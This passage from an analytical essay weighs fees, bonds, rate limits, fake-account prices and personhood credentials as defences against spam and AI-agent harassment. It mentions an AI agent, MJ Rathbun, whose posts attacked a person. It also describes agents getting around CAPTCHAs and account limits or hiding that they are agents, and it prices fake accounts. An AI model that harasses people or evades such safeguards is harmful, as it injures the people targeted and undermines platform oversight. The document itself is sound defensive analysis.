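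X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a price increase in 2026 was meant to reduce spam in search results. Its most visible effect was on a legitimate user, the news service Techmeme, which stopped including links in its posts, mainly because of the cost, according to Digital Today. Techmeme's founder doubts that the fee will solve the spam problem.

For an attack that costs $0.70 to generate, the fee adds 2% to the cost if the post has no link and 29% if it has one. An agent could also avoid the fee by using the website through a browser, as a person would.

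An operator may not notice the fee either. X can automatically charge a saved card for more credit, for example $25 whenever the balance falls below $5, which is enough for 125 posts with links or 1,666 without. X limits these purchases to one every five minutes and lets operators set a maximum for each billing period. If an operator is negligent, that maximum may limit harassment more than the fee does, because the agent has to stop when it reaches the maximum, although a single attack would cost less than almost any maximum an operator might set.

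### The fee each attacker would notice

The earlier examples give a rough idea of how high a fee would have to be, but two of them need an extra assumption. The first is that the negligent operator's agent, which costs $58 a month to run, posts once a day and that the operator will shut it down if the total exceeds $100. The second is that one in a hundred victims of tailored extortion pays $578.

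The table also shows what the same fee would cost an ordinary person who sends or posts one message a day. The last column is for someone who lives on $5 a day.

| Attacker | Fee needed per message | Ordinary user's cost per year | Share of a $5-a-day income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spammer | 0.0004 cents | 0.15 cents | under 0.001% |
| Sextortion spammer | 0.11 cents | 40 cents | 0.02% |
| Campaign organiser | $1.30 | $475 | 26% |
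| Negligent operator | $1.40 | $511 | 28% |
| Tailored extortionist | $5.08 | $1,854 | 102% |
| Person with a grudge | $48.30 | $17,630 | 966% |

A one-cent fee would stop both kinds of bulk spam and cost the ordinary user $3.65 a year, which is 0.2% of the income of someone living on $5 a day. The next attacker on the list would not notice a fee until it was more than a hundred times as high. A fee that high would already be unaffordable for the person on $5 a day and too much for most people who just want to chat.

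Entry fees are easier to bear because people pay them only once, but the burden is just as unequal. A software developer earning $60 an hour earns MetaFilter's $5 fee in five minutes, while someone earning $5 a day needs a whole day. X charged about the same in the Philippines as in New Zealand, where wages are several times higher.

A site could charge less in poor countries, but attackers would register there, or pay someone there to do it. Waivers have a similar problem, because the site has to find out who deserves one. Haughey gave free accounts to people he met at conferences, which works for a small site. The tribunals examined each applicant's savings and income, and far fewer people applied than the government had predicted. A forum that checked its users this thoroughly would know who they were and could ban abusers without charging anyone.

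## Bonds: deposits forfeited for bad behaviour

A bond is a deposit that senders get back if they behave well and forfeit if they don't. It can cost a harasser far more than a restaurant reviewer, whereas a posting fee costs both the same amount. But this works only if someone can reliably tell the two apart.

### What a bond costs each sender

For a deposit of *S* dollars, the average cost of a post is:

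- for an abuser, *q* × *S*
- for an honest sender, *e* × *S* + *h*

Here *q* is the chance that an abusive post leads to forfeiture, *e* is the chance that an honest post does so by mistake, and *h* is the cost of having the money tied up.

In the earlier example, a charge had to exceed $48.30 to deter someone with a grudge, so *q* × *S* must exceed that amount. If the judge catches 99% of attacks, a deposit of $48.79 is enough. Suppose the judge also punishes 1% of honest posts, and the forum holds each deposit for 30 days while interest rates are 5% a year. An honest poster then loses an average of 69 cents, made up of 49 cents from mistaken penalties and 20 cents in interest, while a fee that deters the same attacker would cost the honest poster $48.30.

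An error rate of 1% is about what companies claimed for the spam filters in Liu and Camp's model. Telling abuse from criticism is harder, and the advantage shrinks quickly as the judge makes more mistakes:

| Judge's error rate, in both directions | Deposit needed | Honest poster's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48.79 | $0.69 |
| 5% | $50.84 | $2.75 |
| 10% | $53.67 | $5.59 |
| 20% | $60.38 | $12.32 |
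| 30% | $69.00 | $20.98 |
| 50% | $96.60 | $48.70 |

If a judge is wrong half the time, which is no better than chance, an honest poster pays slightly more than the fee.

The two error rates do not have to be equal. A judge who acts only in flagrant cases might catch half of the attacks and wrongly punish one honest post in a thousand. This leniency would raise the required deposit to $96.60, but the honest poster's average cost would be only 50 cents. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) uses the same idea in proposing a refundable deposit for papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Reviewers often disagree about borderline papers but are much more consistent about bad ones, so authors would forfeit the deposit in cases such as uniformly low ratings.

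Even a good judge will wrongly take many deposits if most posts are ordinary. On the forum imagined earlier, with 990 ordinary posts and ten attacks a week, a judge who reviewed every post with a 1% error rate would take about ten deposits from attackers and ten from ordinary users each week. If the bond then deterred all the attackers, every remaining forfeiture would be a mistake.

A forum could hold one deposit per account instead of one per post, which would be cheaper for regular users. But if a verdict takes a day, an agent that runs every half hour could publish 48 attacks before losing its $48.79 deposit, which works out to about a dollar per attack.

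### IronPort's Bonded Sender

The email security company IronPort tried bonds on bulk email. According to eWeek's *Pre-Approval for Mass E-Mailers on Tap*, companies in its Bonded Sender programme would leave cash with a neutral party, which would deduct a small amount whenever a recipient complained. In return, their email was more likely to arrive. Senders first had to show a history of good behaviour to TRUSTe, a privacy organisation, which then monitored complaints about them (Microsoft, 2004).

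The size of the bonds varied a lot. *NAI Links With IronPort's Bonded Sender Program* (Internet News, October 2003) gave a minimum of $50,000 for high-volume senders. *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, May 2004) reported much lower amounts. A charity sending up to a million emails a month deposited $250. A company sending five million deposited $1,000 and paid $2,750 in first-year fees, so fees made up most of its outlay.

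Senders forfeited $20 for each complaint beyond one per million emails. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $3.93 per million emails, so a single penalty would have cost about five times that. About 54 penalties per million emails would have wiped out the profit from sextortion spam.

Spammers did not have to join, however, so Bonded Sender could no more make spam unprofitable than Goodmail could.

IronPort donated the forfeited money to the Internet Education Foundation, so recipients gained nothing by complaining falsely. It also adjusted the complaint count to remove mistaken reports. A patent by its co-founder Scott Banister, *Method of electronic message delivery with penalties for unsolicited messages* (2007), covers a related design in which a sender agrees in advance to pay a fine for each message a recipient reports.

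About 50 companies, including Amazon, had joined by May 2004. The email company Return Path later bought the programme and estimated that it covered about 35% of inboxes, according to Adweek. Return Path renamed it Sender Score Certified (SpamAssassin, *Bug 5476*). Scheidell (2008), in *too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, complained that email from bonded senders was more likely than not to be unwanted, and that some had gone to an address that senders could only have collected from a website. This is one user's experience, but there seem to be no public figures on how many senders lost money or whether they behaved better as a result.

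### The attention bond

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes requiring strangers to deposit money with a first message. The recipient announces the amount, *φ*, in advance, and after reading the message either keeps the deposit or returns it. People the recipient already knows pay nothing.

If the recipient keeps the deposit *φ* with probability *p*, a message costs the sender *b* = *pφ* on average. The recipient can treat senders differently, so an old friend risks little while an advertiser should expect to lose the whole deposit. Senders know what their messages contain, so the bond gives them a reason to consider whether a message is worth sending.

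Loder and colleagues argue that a bond can work better than even a perfect filter, one that costs nothing and blocks exactly the messages that aren't worth the recipient's time. Some of those blocked messages would benefit the sender more than they would burden the recipient. A bond lets the sender pay for the recipient's attention, which can leave both better off.

In an example that fits their model, sending is free and each message is worth between 0 and 40 cents to the sender. Reading it leaves the recipient anywhere from 45 cents worse off to 5 cents better off. All values in these ranges are equally likely, and the recipient always keeps the bond. The gains below are in cents, averaged over all the messages people might send.

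| | Messages delivered | Recipient's gain | Sender's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 100% | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Perfect filter | 10% | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 30-cent bond | 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 20-cent bond | 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

By Loder and colleagues' formula, the recipient's best price is half the difference between the sender's highest possible gain and the recipient's average gain, or ½ × (40 − (−20)) = 30 cents. A price of 20 cents would be better for the two together, but the recipient would make less. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may overcharge and so lose messages that were worth sending.

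The comparison with a filter assumes that people act rationally, that the mail system can verify who sent a message, and that handling the deposits costs nothing. The formula also assumes that a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient. The filter does better if the recipient's average loss is about as large as the sender's highest possible gain.

This last assumption fails for harassment. Loder and colleagues list hate mail among the messages that people want to send and nobody wants to receive, but the writer of hate mail often values it because it hurts. The people most willing to lose the deposit may therefore be those whose messages do the most damage. The total in the table would also count the senders' satisfaction as a benefit. A perfect filter would block these messages, which most targets would presumably prefer to being paid for reading them.

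### Refunded message credits on LinkedIn

LinkedIn has used refunds on a large scale, but its first policy, which lasted until January 2015, refunded the wrong senders. Paying members get monthly credits for sending messages, called InMails, to strangers, and LinkedIn returned the credit if the recipient did not reply. OpenView's *LinkedIn's New InMail Policy* (2015) explains that a recruiter who sent 100 messages and got 25 replies received 75 credits back, and that some recruiters exploited this to send generic messages in bulk. Boolean Black Belt's *How to Get Unlimited LinkedIn InMails* calculated that 50 credits could cover more than 400 messages a month if only 10% of recipients replied.

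LinkedIn then reversed the rule. Its *InMail message credits and renewal process* says that senders get a credit back if the recipient accepts, answers or even declines the message within 90 days. They lose the credit only if the recipient doesn't respond in that time.

Silence is a poor test of whether a message was spam. RecruitingBlogs' *What is the Commercial Use Limit on LinkedIn Search?* put the usual reply rate at 20 to 30%, so typical senders would now lose 70 to 80% of their credits. If a careful recruiter gets replies to 30% of messages and a spammer to 5%, the recruiter loses 70% of their credits and the spammer loses 95%, so the spammer pays only 1.4 times as much per message.

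Recruiters disagreed about the change. *Work Around New LinkedIn InMail Policy in 2015*, a post on the blog booleanstrings, objected that busy people often ignore legitimate messages. A training manager quoted in Recruiter's *LinkedIn InMail changes lead to mixed feelings in recruitment industry* (2015) expected the change to make recruiters with low reply rates write better messages. LinkedIn does not seem to have published figures that would settle the disagreement.

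### Deposits for bug reports

Bug bounty programmes have a stronger case for bonds, because an expert can usually check whether a reported flaw is real. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen proposed a deposit of about $100 after his company had spent a lot of engineering time on bad AI-written reports. He would return it to anyone who had made an earnest attempt, even if they were wrong. He also warned that people might argue about what counts as earnest, and that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects and keep the deposits.

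Some programmes already require deposits, but their rules differ:

- **Cantina:** In Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, the amount varies by programme, with $10 and $100 as examples. Reporters get it back for a genuine mistake, but lose it for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, or for exaggerating how serious a flaw is.
- **Code4rena:** According to Code4rena's *Bounties*, every report requires 25 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Reporters lose it if the report is invalid, even if they acted in good faith. The company whose software they tested usually decides, but they can appeal.

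Under Cantina's rules, a valid report earns a refund of the deposit and an AI-generated one forfeits it, but curl's recent experience shows that a report can be both valid and AI-generated.

curl's old bounty, which paid about $1,100 per genuine flaw, gives an idea of how large a deposit has to be. Under Code4rena's rule, a $25 deposit makes a report unprofitable if its chance of being right is below 2.2%, and a $100 deposit raises that to 8.3%. At curl's 5% success rate in early 2025, an average report would still have been worth sending with a $25 deposit, for an expected profit of about $31, but would have lost $40 with a $100 deposit.

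Stenberg considered a refundable fee that year. He thought it would probably slow bad reports down a lot, but he found it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money, and he did not want to manage it. One reader replied that people might publish a flaw or sell it to criminals instead of paying to report it.

No programme seems to have published the number or quality of its reports before and after introducing a deposit. Sherlock's *Bug bounties* page says its deposits "discourage spam", but the page advertises the service and gives no figures. Ethereum requires reporters to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency, so nobody has to decide who deserves a refund, but this makes the charge a fee rather than a deposit.

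### Bonds for AI agents

Developers on the Ethereum blockchain are discussing bonds for AI agents that do paid work. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), one of two draft standards that provide the background, describes public registries for agents' identities, feedback on them and independent checks of their work. Under one option, validators put up money and rerun a job to check the result, but the draft leaves others to set the rules for forfeiting that money.

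*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client pays an agent. The client puts the money in escrow, the agent submits its work, and a single evaluator, who can be the client, either releases the payment or refunds it. The agent posts no bond, so the most it can lose is its payment. Developers can add a bond through optional extensions.

In the *ERC-8183* (2026) discussion thread, a developer posting as Trishir proposed an extension called AgentBond. An agent would put up a bond before accepting a job, and the client would receive the money if the agent failed. To settle a dispute, two out of three reviewers would have to agree. Trishir had deployed the contracts only on a test network, and estimated that recording a whole job would cost $10 to $30 on Ethereum's main network but only 1 to 5 cents on cheaper networks built on top of it.

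Developers disagree about who should get a forfeited bond. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues that it should go to the injured client, up to the amount of damage that a judge finds. Moonbeam objects to destroying the money because that punishes the agent without helping the client. It also thinks clients will be more willing to hire unknown agents if they can expect compensation. The company is building a product around this idea and had not yet deployed its own contracts, so its post is a statement of position.

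Compensation also gives victims a reason to report abuse. Without it, fewer will report, and the chance of forfeiture falls. But compensation also rewards false complaints, and an operator about to lose a bond could try to recover it by posing as a victim. Moonbeam's cap is meant to prevent people from profiting, but it would do little in a case like Shambaugh's. The earlier estimate of the target's lost time was $240, about five times the $48.79 deposit, so a plausible false claim could take the whole bond.

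Loder and colleagues mention that forfeited deposits could instead go to a charity or the government. Bonded Sender, for example, donated the money that senders forfeited. A compromise would be to pay victims for documented expenses and donate the rest.

Collusion is also a problem. Participants in the *ERC-8183* thread point out that a blockchain contract can check that the agent and the evaluator use different addresses, but not that different people control them. One suggests choosing evaluators at random from a pool of people who have put up their own deposits. This would make it harder for an agent to approve its own work, unless its operator controlled much of the pool.

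None of this would have helped Shambaugh, because the bonds protect clients who hire agents and he had hired nobody. A site such as GitHub could require agents to post bonds that also cover harm to third parties, but an operator could avoid this by not declaring that the account belongs to an agent. Clients rarely use even the existing protections, according to Moonbeam, which cites a participant's report of twelve dispute resolution requests among 96,475 registered agents.

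### Who decides whether a post was abuse

A bond lets a site penalise an anonymous harasser without finding out who the operator is, because the site already has the money. A court judgment is worth little until someone identifies the operator.

It is hard to decide when a deposit should be forfeited. A count of complaints may be enough for spam, and an expert can test the claim in a bug report. For a hostile post, someone has to decide whether it is true, whether the author had a legitimate reason to write it and whether it went too far. Reasonable judges could disagree about a post as mixed as MJ Rathbun's.

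A panel of three reviewers can reduce mistakes. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. At 15 minutes per reviewer and a dollar a minute, the panel costs $45 per complaint, almost as much as the deposit. Reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes, so the panel may be wrong more than 10% of the time.

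Letting the target decide whether the deposit is forfeited is cheaper, and it can work for private messages, because nobody has a right to a stranger's attention. It works badly for public criticism, because a restaurant could keep the deposit behind every negative review. If a hundred honest reviewers each lost $48.79, the restaurant would collect $4,879. Sending the money to charity would remove the profit, but the restaurant would still have a reason to punish its critics.

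Loder and colleagues give four reasons why a recipient might return a deposit even when keeping it would be profitable. A refund can show interest in further contact, build a reputation that attracts other senders and help the recipient compete for them. Two people who often write to each other may also save themselves trouble by no longer asking for deposits. None of these reasons gives a restaurant much reason to refund a hostile reviewer.

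Attackers can abuse the complaints procedure too. An agent could report each of Shambaugh's four posts about the affair for a few cents, and if the complaints succeeded, he would lose $195. Even if they all failed, moderators would have to read them. A site could also require a deposit from people who complain, but even at $5 per complaint, the target of a 500-post campaign would need $2,500 to report every post.

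A bond scheme can avoid judging posts by never forfeiting the deposit. Bugtus, a user of the decentralised social network Nostr, suggested backing posts or accounts with money that the owner cannot spend for a fixed time. The cost is the interest the owner gives up. At 5% a year, a cost of $48.30 would require locking up $966 for a year. Without a judge, honest users pay the same cost as harassers, so the deposit is in effect a fee that requires a lot of savings.

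### Critics who cannot afford the deposit

Even if the judge is fair, poor people still have to find the money for the deposit. At a 10% error rate the deposit is $53.67, almost eleven days' income for someone living on $5 a day. That person would lose $5.59 on average, more than a day's income, but in any one case they would lose either a little interest or the whole deposit. Someone with $60 in savings might reasonably refuse that risk even if they were sure of being right.

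Requiring deposits may most affect the people with the most to report, such as tenants criticising a landlord or workers criticising an employer. The landlord or employer can often afford a deposit, and can also afford to dispute the tenant's or worker's deposit.

When British tribunals charged fees, claims fell by 73%, even though people with strong cases could hope to get the fee back, much like a bond. This suggests that the prospect of a refund may not reassure people enough. The comparison is imperfect because claimants also had to worry about whether the employer would pay, but people deciding whether to post would also be unsure of getting their money back.

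*Want Better ML Reviews?* proposes deposits of credits that researchers earn, instead of money. A standard review might earn one credit, and submitting a paper might require a deposit of ten. A forum could give its members credits for moderating posts or answering questions. A critic with little money could then work for the deposit, although someone with an urgent complaint would have to do the work first. An AI agent could earn the same credits for a few cents if a language model can do the work well enough to pass as a person.

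## Rate limits and the price of a new account

A rate limit is a cap on how many actions one account or address may take in a given time. Unlike a deposit, it costs nothing for people who stay under it, so a tenant with no savings can post as often as their landlord. It also works without anyone deciding which posts are abusive. But an attacker who reaches the limit on one account can open another.

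### How a token bucket works

A common kind of rate limit is the token bucket. (These tokens are unrelated to the ones language model companies charge for.) The site gives each account an imaginary bucket with room for, say, five tokens, and adds one token an hour until the bucket is full. Each post uses one token, and an account with an empty bucket has to wait for the next token.

If the bucket holds *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour, the most an account can post in *T* hours is

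*B* + *r* × *T*

In this example, that is 5 + 24 = 29 posts in a day. Someone who has been away can write five quick replies in an argument, then one an hour. A simpler cap of 29 posts a day, resetting at midnight, would let an account publish 58 posts within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

Neither limit would have constrained MJ Rathbun. The bucket would have allowed 64 posts in the 59 hours that the agent's account was active, and the attack took two blog posts and a comment.

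### The added cost per message

A disposable identity is an account cheap enough to abandon once a site blocks it. Using many of them at once is called a Sybil attack, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

Suppose an account costs *a* dollars and the site blocks it after *n* messages. The attacker needs a new account for every *n* messages, so the imposed cost per message is

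*t* = *a* ÷ *n*

The rate limit keeps *n* small. If moderators take *D* hours to block an account, it can send at most *B* + *r* × *D* messages before then. With the bucket above and a one-day delay, that is 29 messages, so a ten-cent account adds about a third of a cent to the cost of each message. Without a limit, an agent posting once a second could send 86,400 messages in that day, and the account would add about 0.0001 cents to the cost of each.

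The limit therefore raises the cost per message by a factor of about 3,000, to a third of a cent, which is still very little. If moderators took an hour instead of a day, the cost would rise to 1.7 cents. If accounts are free, *t* is zero no matter how strict the limit is.

### What fake accounts cost

Most large platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message, on the assumption that phone numbers are harder to get than email addresses. Vendors receive these codes through SIM farms, racks of equipment holding thousands of SIM cards, and sell the codes to anyone who wants fake accounts. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues track the prices of these codes for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table uses these averages to calculate the added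 cost per message.

| Code for | Price | Blocked after 1 message | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, all countries | $0.10 | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | 26 cents | 2.6 cents | 0.26 cents |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $1.02 | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $3.24 | 32 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $4.93 | 49 cents | 4.9 cents |

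By the earlier estimates, a charge of 0.11 cents per message would have removed the profit from sextortion spam. A platform whose accounts sell for ten cents could impose that cost by blocking each account within about 90 messages. The campaign organiser is harder to stop because they can afford up to $1.30 per post. Japanese accounts would be too expensive for them only if the platform blocked each one within three posts, and Australian accounts only if it blocked each one within two. A post is worth $50 to the person with a grudge, who could buy any account in the table.

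These are advertised prices for the code alone. According to its *Methodology*, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index averages the prices of a few large vendors, giving more weight to those with more codes in stock, and a typical code costs about 50 cents. When the researchers used codes to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one vendor and more than 90% with another, largely because platforms have learned to recognise virtual phone numbers. If buyers had to pay for failures too, then at a 21% success rate and 26 cents per code, each verified account would cost $1.24.

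CAPTCHAs, the tests that ask visitors to prove they are human, add at most half a cent to the cost of each attempt. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists solving services at $0.10 to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. It reports that these services passed every explicit challenge, but only 23% of checks by a system that scores visitors in the background.

The price of a fake comment is a useful check on these figures. In a 2022 study that Dek co-wrote, about $10 bought 200 fake comments on social media, or about five cents each, including the use of the account.

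### SIM card rules

A verification code for a Russian number cost 8 cents on average, and one for a Japanese number cost about 60 times as much. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy them. A comparison between countries cannot show how much of the difference comes from the ID rules.

Even strict SIM rules in one country do little for a platform that accepts phone numbers from everywhere, because attackers will buy the cheapest numbers. Roozenbeek points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram show people's phone numbers, so a foreign account stands out. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a local verification code rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but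 the team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. This suggests that a country's SIM rules protect its residents mainly on services where users can see an account's country. X now labels accounts by country, but many vendors sell ways around such labels.

Two countries have recently acted against the sellers. Russia banned registering accounts for other people, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian codes, though vendors based in Russia still sell codes for other countries. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its ban on SIM farms was due to start six months later. The Act makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason, with an unlimited fine in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) explains to police and the public what the offences are and which uses of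 multi-SIM devices remain legal.

It is too early to know how the British ban has affected prices. A British code cost 10 cents before the ban. Even if the price rose to the Australian level, someone who did not need a British number could buy an American one for 26 cents.

### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp limits how fast messages spread, as well as who can open an account. In January 2019 it cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already been through at least five forwards. WhatsApp reported that total forwarding fell by 25% after the first change, and that forwarding of these "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70% after the second. Neither figure counts people who copied the text into a new message.

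A cap on how many chats a user can forward a message to can work well on some messages and badly on others. As a simple model, suppose that an average of 0.3 people in each chat that receives a message want to forward it. If each of them forwards it to five chats, every chat leads to 1.5 more, and the message keeps spreading. If each can forward it to only one chat, every chat leads to 0.3 more, and the message soon dies out. But if an average of two people per chat want to forward it, the number of new chats can double at each step even with a cap of one.

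Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when they simulated the five-chat limit using data from public WhatsApp groups. The limit could delay a message considerably but did not stop a highly viral one.

A delay still helps the target of an attack, who needs time to reply. The cap also barely affects ordinary users, who rarely need to send the same message to many chats.

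### Account age and application forms

Some sites restrict new accounts until they reach a certain age. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email from a self-described autonomous AI agent called Tenner. Tenner wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and that in the first 20 hours CAPTCHAs, distrusted network addresses and slow payment systems had stopped it, but no identity check had. It also wrote that the forum lemmy.world had deleted one of its posts because its account was less than seven days old. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and Schneier accepts that a person may have written the email.

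If the story is true, the seven-day rule worked because the agent had only one day. An operator who plans ahead can open a hundred accounts for $10 and wait a week. They may not have to wait, because the Cambridge team found small vendors who resell existing accounts. An age rule therefore works best against impulsive attacks. MJ Rathbun's attack took about two hours, but the agent already had a blog.

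Tenner also complained that sites block agents whether or not they openly identify themselves, so agents have a reason to hide. That is a fair objection to rules that single out agents, but it doesn't apply to a limit on every new account.

Another restriction is a written application. A second email to Schneier describes a survey of 477 servers running Lemmy, the forum software behind lemmy.world. Of these, 257 ask applicants to answer a question, which a language model can do for a fraction of a cent. Eight include a trap for language models, such as an instruction for bots to ignore the question and add 24 and 24. According to the email, the trap works only on naive models.

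### GitHub's limits on outside contributors

GitHub introduced several controls in 2026 for projects with too many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In February, GitHub (2026) began letting projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people who can change the code directly. In June, GitHub added a limit on how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Later that month, GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to issues, the threads where people report bugs. GitHub then let organisations apply one pull request limit to all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

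Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The post quotes three maintainers who like the limits, but gives no figures for their effect. One maintainer, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, says the limits have made his team want to review pull requests again, because they know no one person has just opened five or ten bad ones.

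Data on bad pull requests suggest that the effect of rate limits may be small. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as AI slop. It found 1,786, from 1,074 accounts. The median account had sent only one, although the most prolific had sent 52.

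Even a limit of one such request per account ever, across all projects, would have left 1,074 requests, removing at most 40%. GitHub's limit is much weaker because it counts only requests open at the same time in the same project. Maintainers typically closed these requests within three days, after which the account could send another. GitHub also acknowledges that the limit doesn't stop someone from sending one request to each of several hundred projects.

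The monthly totals also show no visible drop after the limit arrived in mid-June. Maintainers flagged 342 of the pull requests opened in May, 327 in June and 335 in July. This is weak evidence, because many projects may not have turned the limit on. Two projects also account for 42% of all flagged requests, so the totals depend heavily on those two.

Some projects have written their own rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of AI policies, cites Kilo Code, which limits each contributor to three pull requests. Under the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), people with three or fewer accepted pull requests need permission before they propose new features for Godot, a free game engine, so they have to start with bug fixes and documentation. The foundation wants to reduce slop without driving away people who might become maintainers.

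Since 28 October, GitHub projects have been able to automatically exempt outsiders from limits on contributions if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough pull requests accepted (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). An old account is easy to get, but a record of accepted pull requests is much harder to fake because a maintainer has to approve each one. An agent that writes good small fixes could still earn such a record.

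Chiang mainly objects that these controls reduce volume but do not establish whom to trust. The attacker who put a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, in 2024 had first done useful work on the project for more than two years. The Shai-Hulud worm spread malicious code through developers' existing accounts. A record of good work makes an account harder to replace, but it also gives attackers more reason to steal it.

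These restrictions hurt newcomers most. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes a commenter who called the February controls "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and said they would "gatekeep new members". Chiang worries more about the limits on issues, because people who do not write code mainly use issues to report problems. Maintainers who accept issues only from collaborators may never hear about a bug that only users encounter.

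### Personhood credentials

All of these limits would be stronger if each person could have only one account. A site could ensure this by checking passports, but it would then know everyone's name. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed personhood credentials as an alternative. DiResta, who helped develop the idea, describes it in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then gives them one. The person can use it on many websites. They have a different pseudonym on each site, and sites cannot link these pseudonyms by comparing them.

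This would change the calculation *t* = *a* ÷ *n* because a ban would last. A person banned from a forum could not return under another name for ten cents. They would need a credential from another issuer or one that belongs to someone else.

Issuers can check for uniqueness in several ways. World, probably the best-known private issuer, scans people's irises and compares the scans with those already on file. Other companies check a passport or driving licence, often with a short video to show that the owner is present. BrightID analyses who vouches for whom in an anonymous social network. Some systems rely on a trusted device, but a device alone does not prove that its user is human or owns no other devices.

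### An anonymous quota, step by step

A forum can also enforce a limit without giving people even a pseudonym. It accepts only posts that come with a valid token, and an issuer gives each person a fixed number of tokens a day. But the issuer knows who received each token, so it could help the forum identify who wrote a post. David Chaum solved this in the early 1980s with the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it.

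This example uses very small numbers and a quota of ten posts a day. The issuer publishes the number 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33.

1. The user's device picks a random token number, 19, and a random multiplier, 2. It tells nobody either number yet.
2. It cubes the multiplier and multiplies the token number by the result, which gives 19 × 8 = 152. The remainder is 20, and the device sends this to the issuer.
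3. The issuer checks that this person has had fewer than ten signatures today. It then raises 20 to the power of its secret, 7, which leaves a remainder of 26, and sends that back.
4. The device divides 26 by its multiplier and gets 13. This is the issuer's signature on 19.
5. To publish a post, the device sends the forum the token number 19 and the signature 13, without a name.
6. The forum cubes the signature. Since 13³ = 2,197 = 66 × 33 + 19, the signature matches the token. The forum checks that nobody has used token 19 before, records it and publishes the post.

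The division in step 4 works because the issuer computed 19⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves the same remainder as 2. Dividing by 2 therefore leaves 19⁷, the signature the issuer would have produced if it had seen the token.

The issuer saw only 20 and 26, and the forum sees only 19 and 13. Even if they compare records, they cannot match the two pairs. A token number of 2 with a multiplier of 10 would also have led the device to send 20, as would most other token numbers with a suitable multiplier.

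Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret from a number as small as 33. They also sign a hash of the token number, since otherwise a cheat could pick a signature, cube it and present the result as a token. The issuer can change its secret every day to stop people saving up tokens for one large attack. Cloudflare and Apple already use related tokens to let people skip CAPTCHAs.

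The forum can check only that the author is within their quota. It cannot tell whether two posts come from the same person, so it cannot ban a harasser, who will get ten more tokens the next day. A pseudonym for each site makes bans possible, but it also links everything a person writes there. The pseudonym is probably the better choice for a forum where harassment is a concern.

### Objections to credentials

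Any test of personhood will reject some real people. DiResta notes that some people have no eyes or hands to scan, and that manual work can wear down fingerprints. In India, failed checks in Aadhaar, the national identity system, have reportedly kept people from getting food rations. Vouching systems may shut out newcomers, dissidents and people with few friends. Accepting several kinds of credential would help, but anyone who qualifies for more than one could then have several identities.

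**Rented credentials.** The issuer can limit each person to one credential but can't ensure that they use it themselves. Someone living on $5 a day might rent theirs out for that amount per day. At ten posts per credential, a 500-post campaign would need 50 credentials and cost $250, or 50 cents a post. That is five times the price of using a new X account for every post, but still less than the $1.30 a post that the organiser can afford. A quota of three posts a day would raise the cost to $835, more than the organiser can afford, but it would also prevent people from having normal conversations. People might charge more if they knew that a ban would last, so lasting bans would help here too. Such a market is plausible, since DiResta reports that agents already hire people through a site called RentAHuman.

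**Central issuers.** An issuer can refuse people, withdraw their credentials or issue credentials to people who do not exist. If most sites accepted only one issuer, anyone without its credential would lose access to much of the internet. Many private issuers depend on government documents, so a state that denies someone a passport could also keep them offline. Having more issuers would reduce this power but let an attacker get more identities, as would having more kinds of credential.

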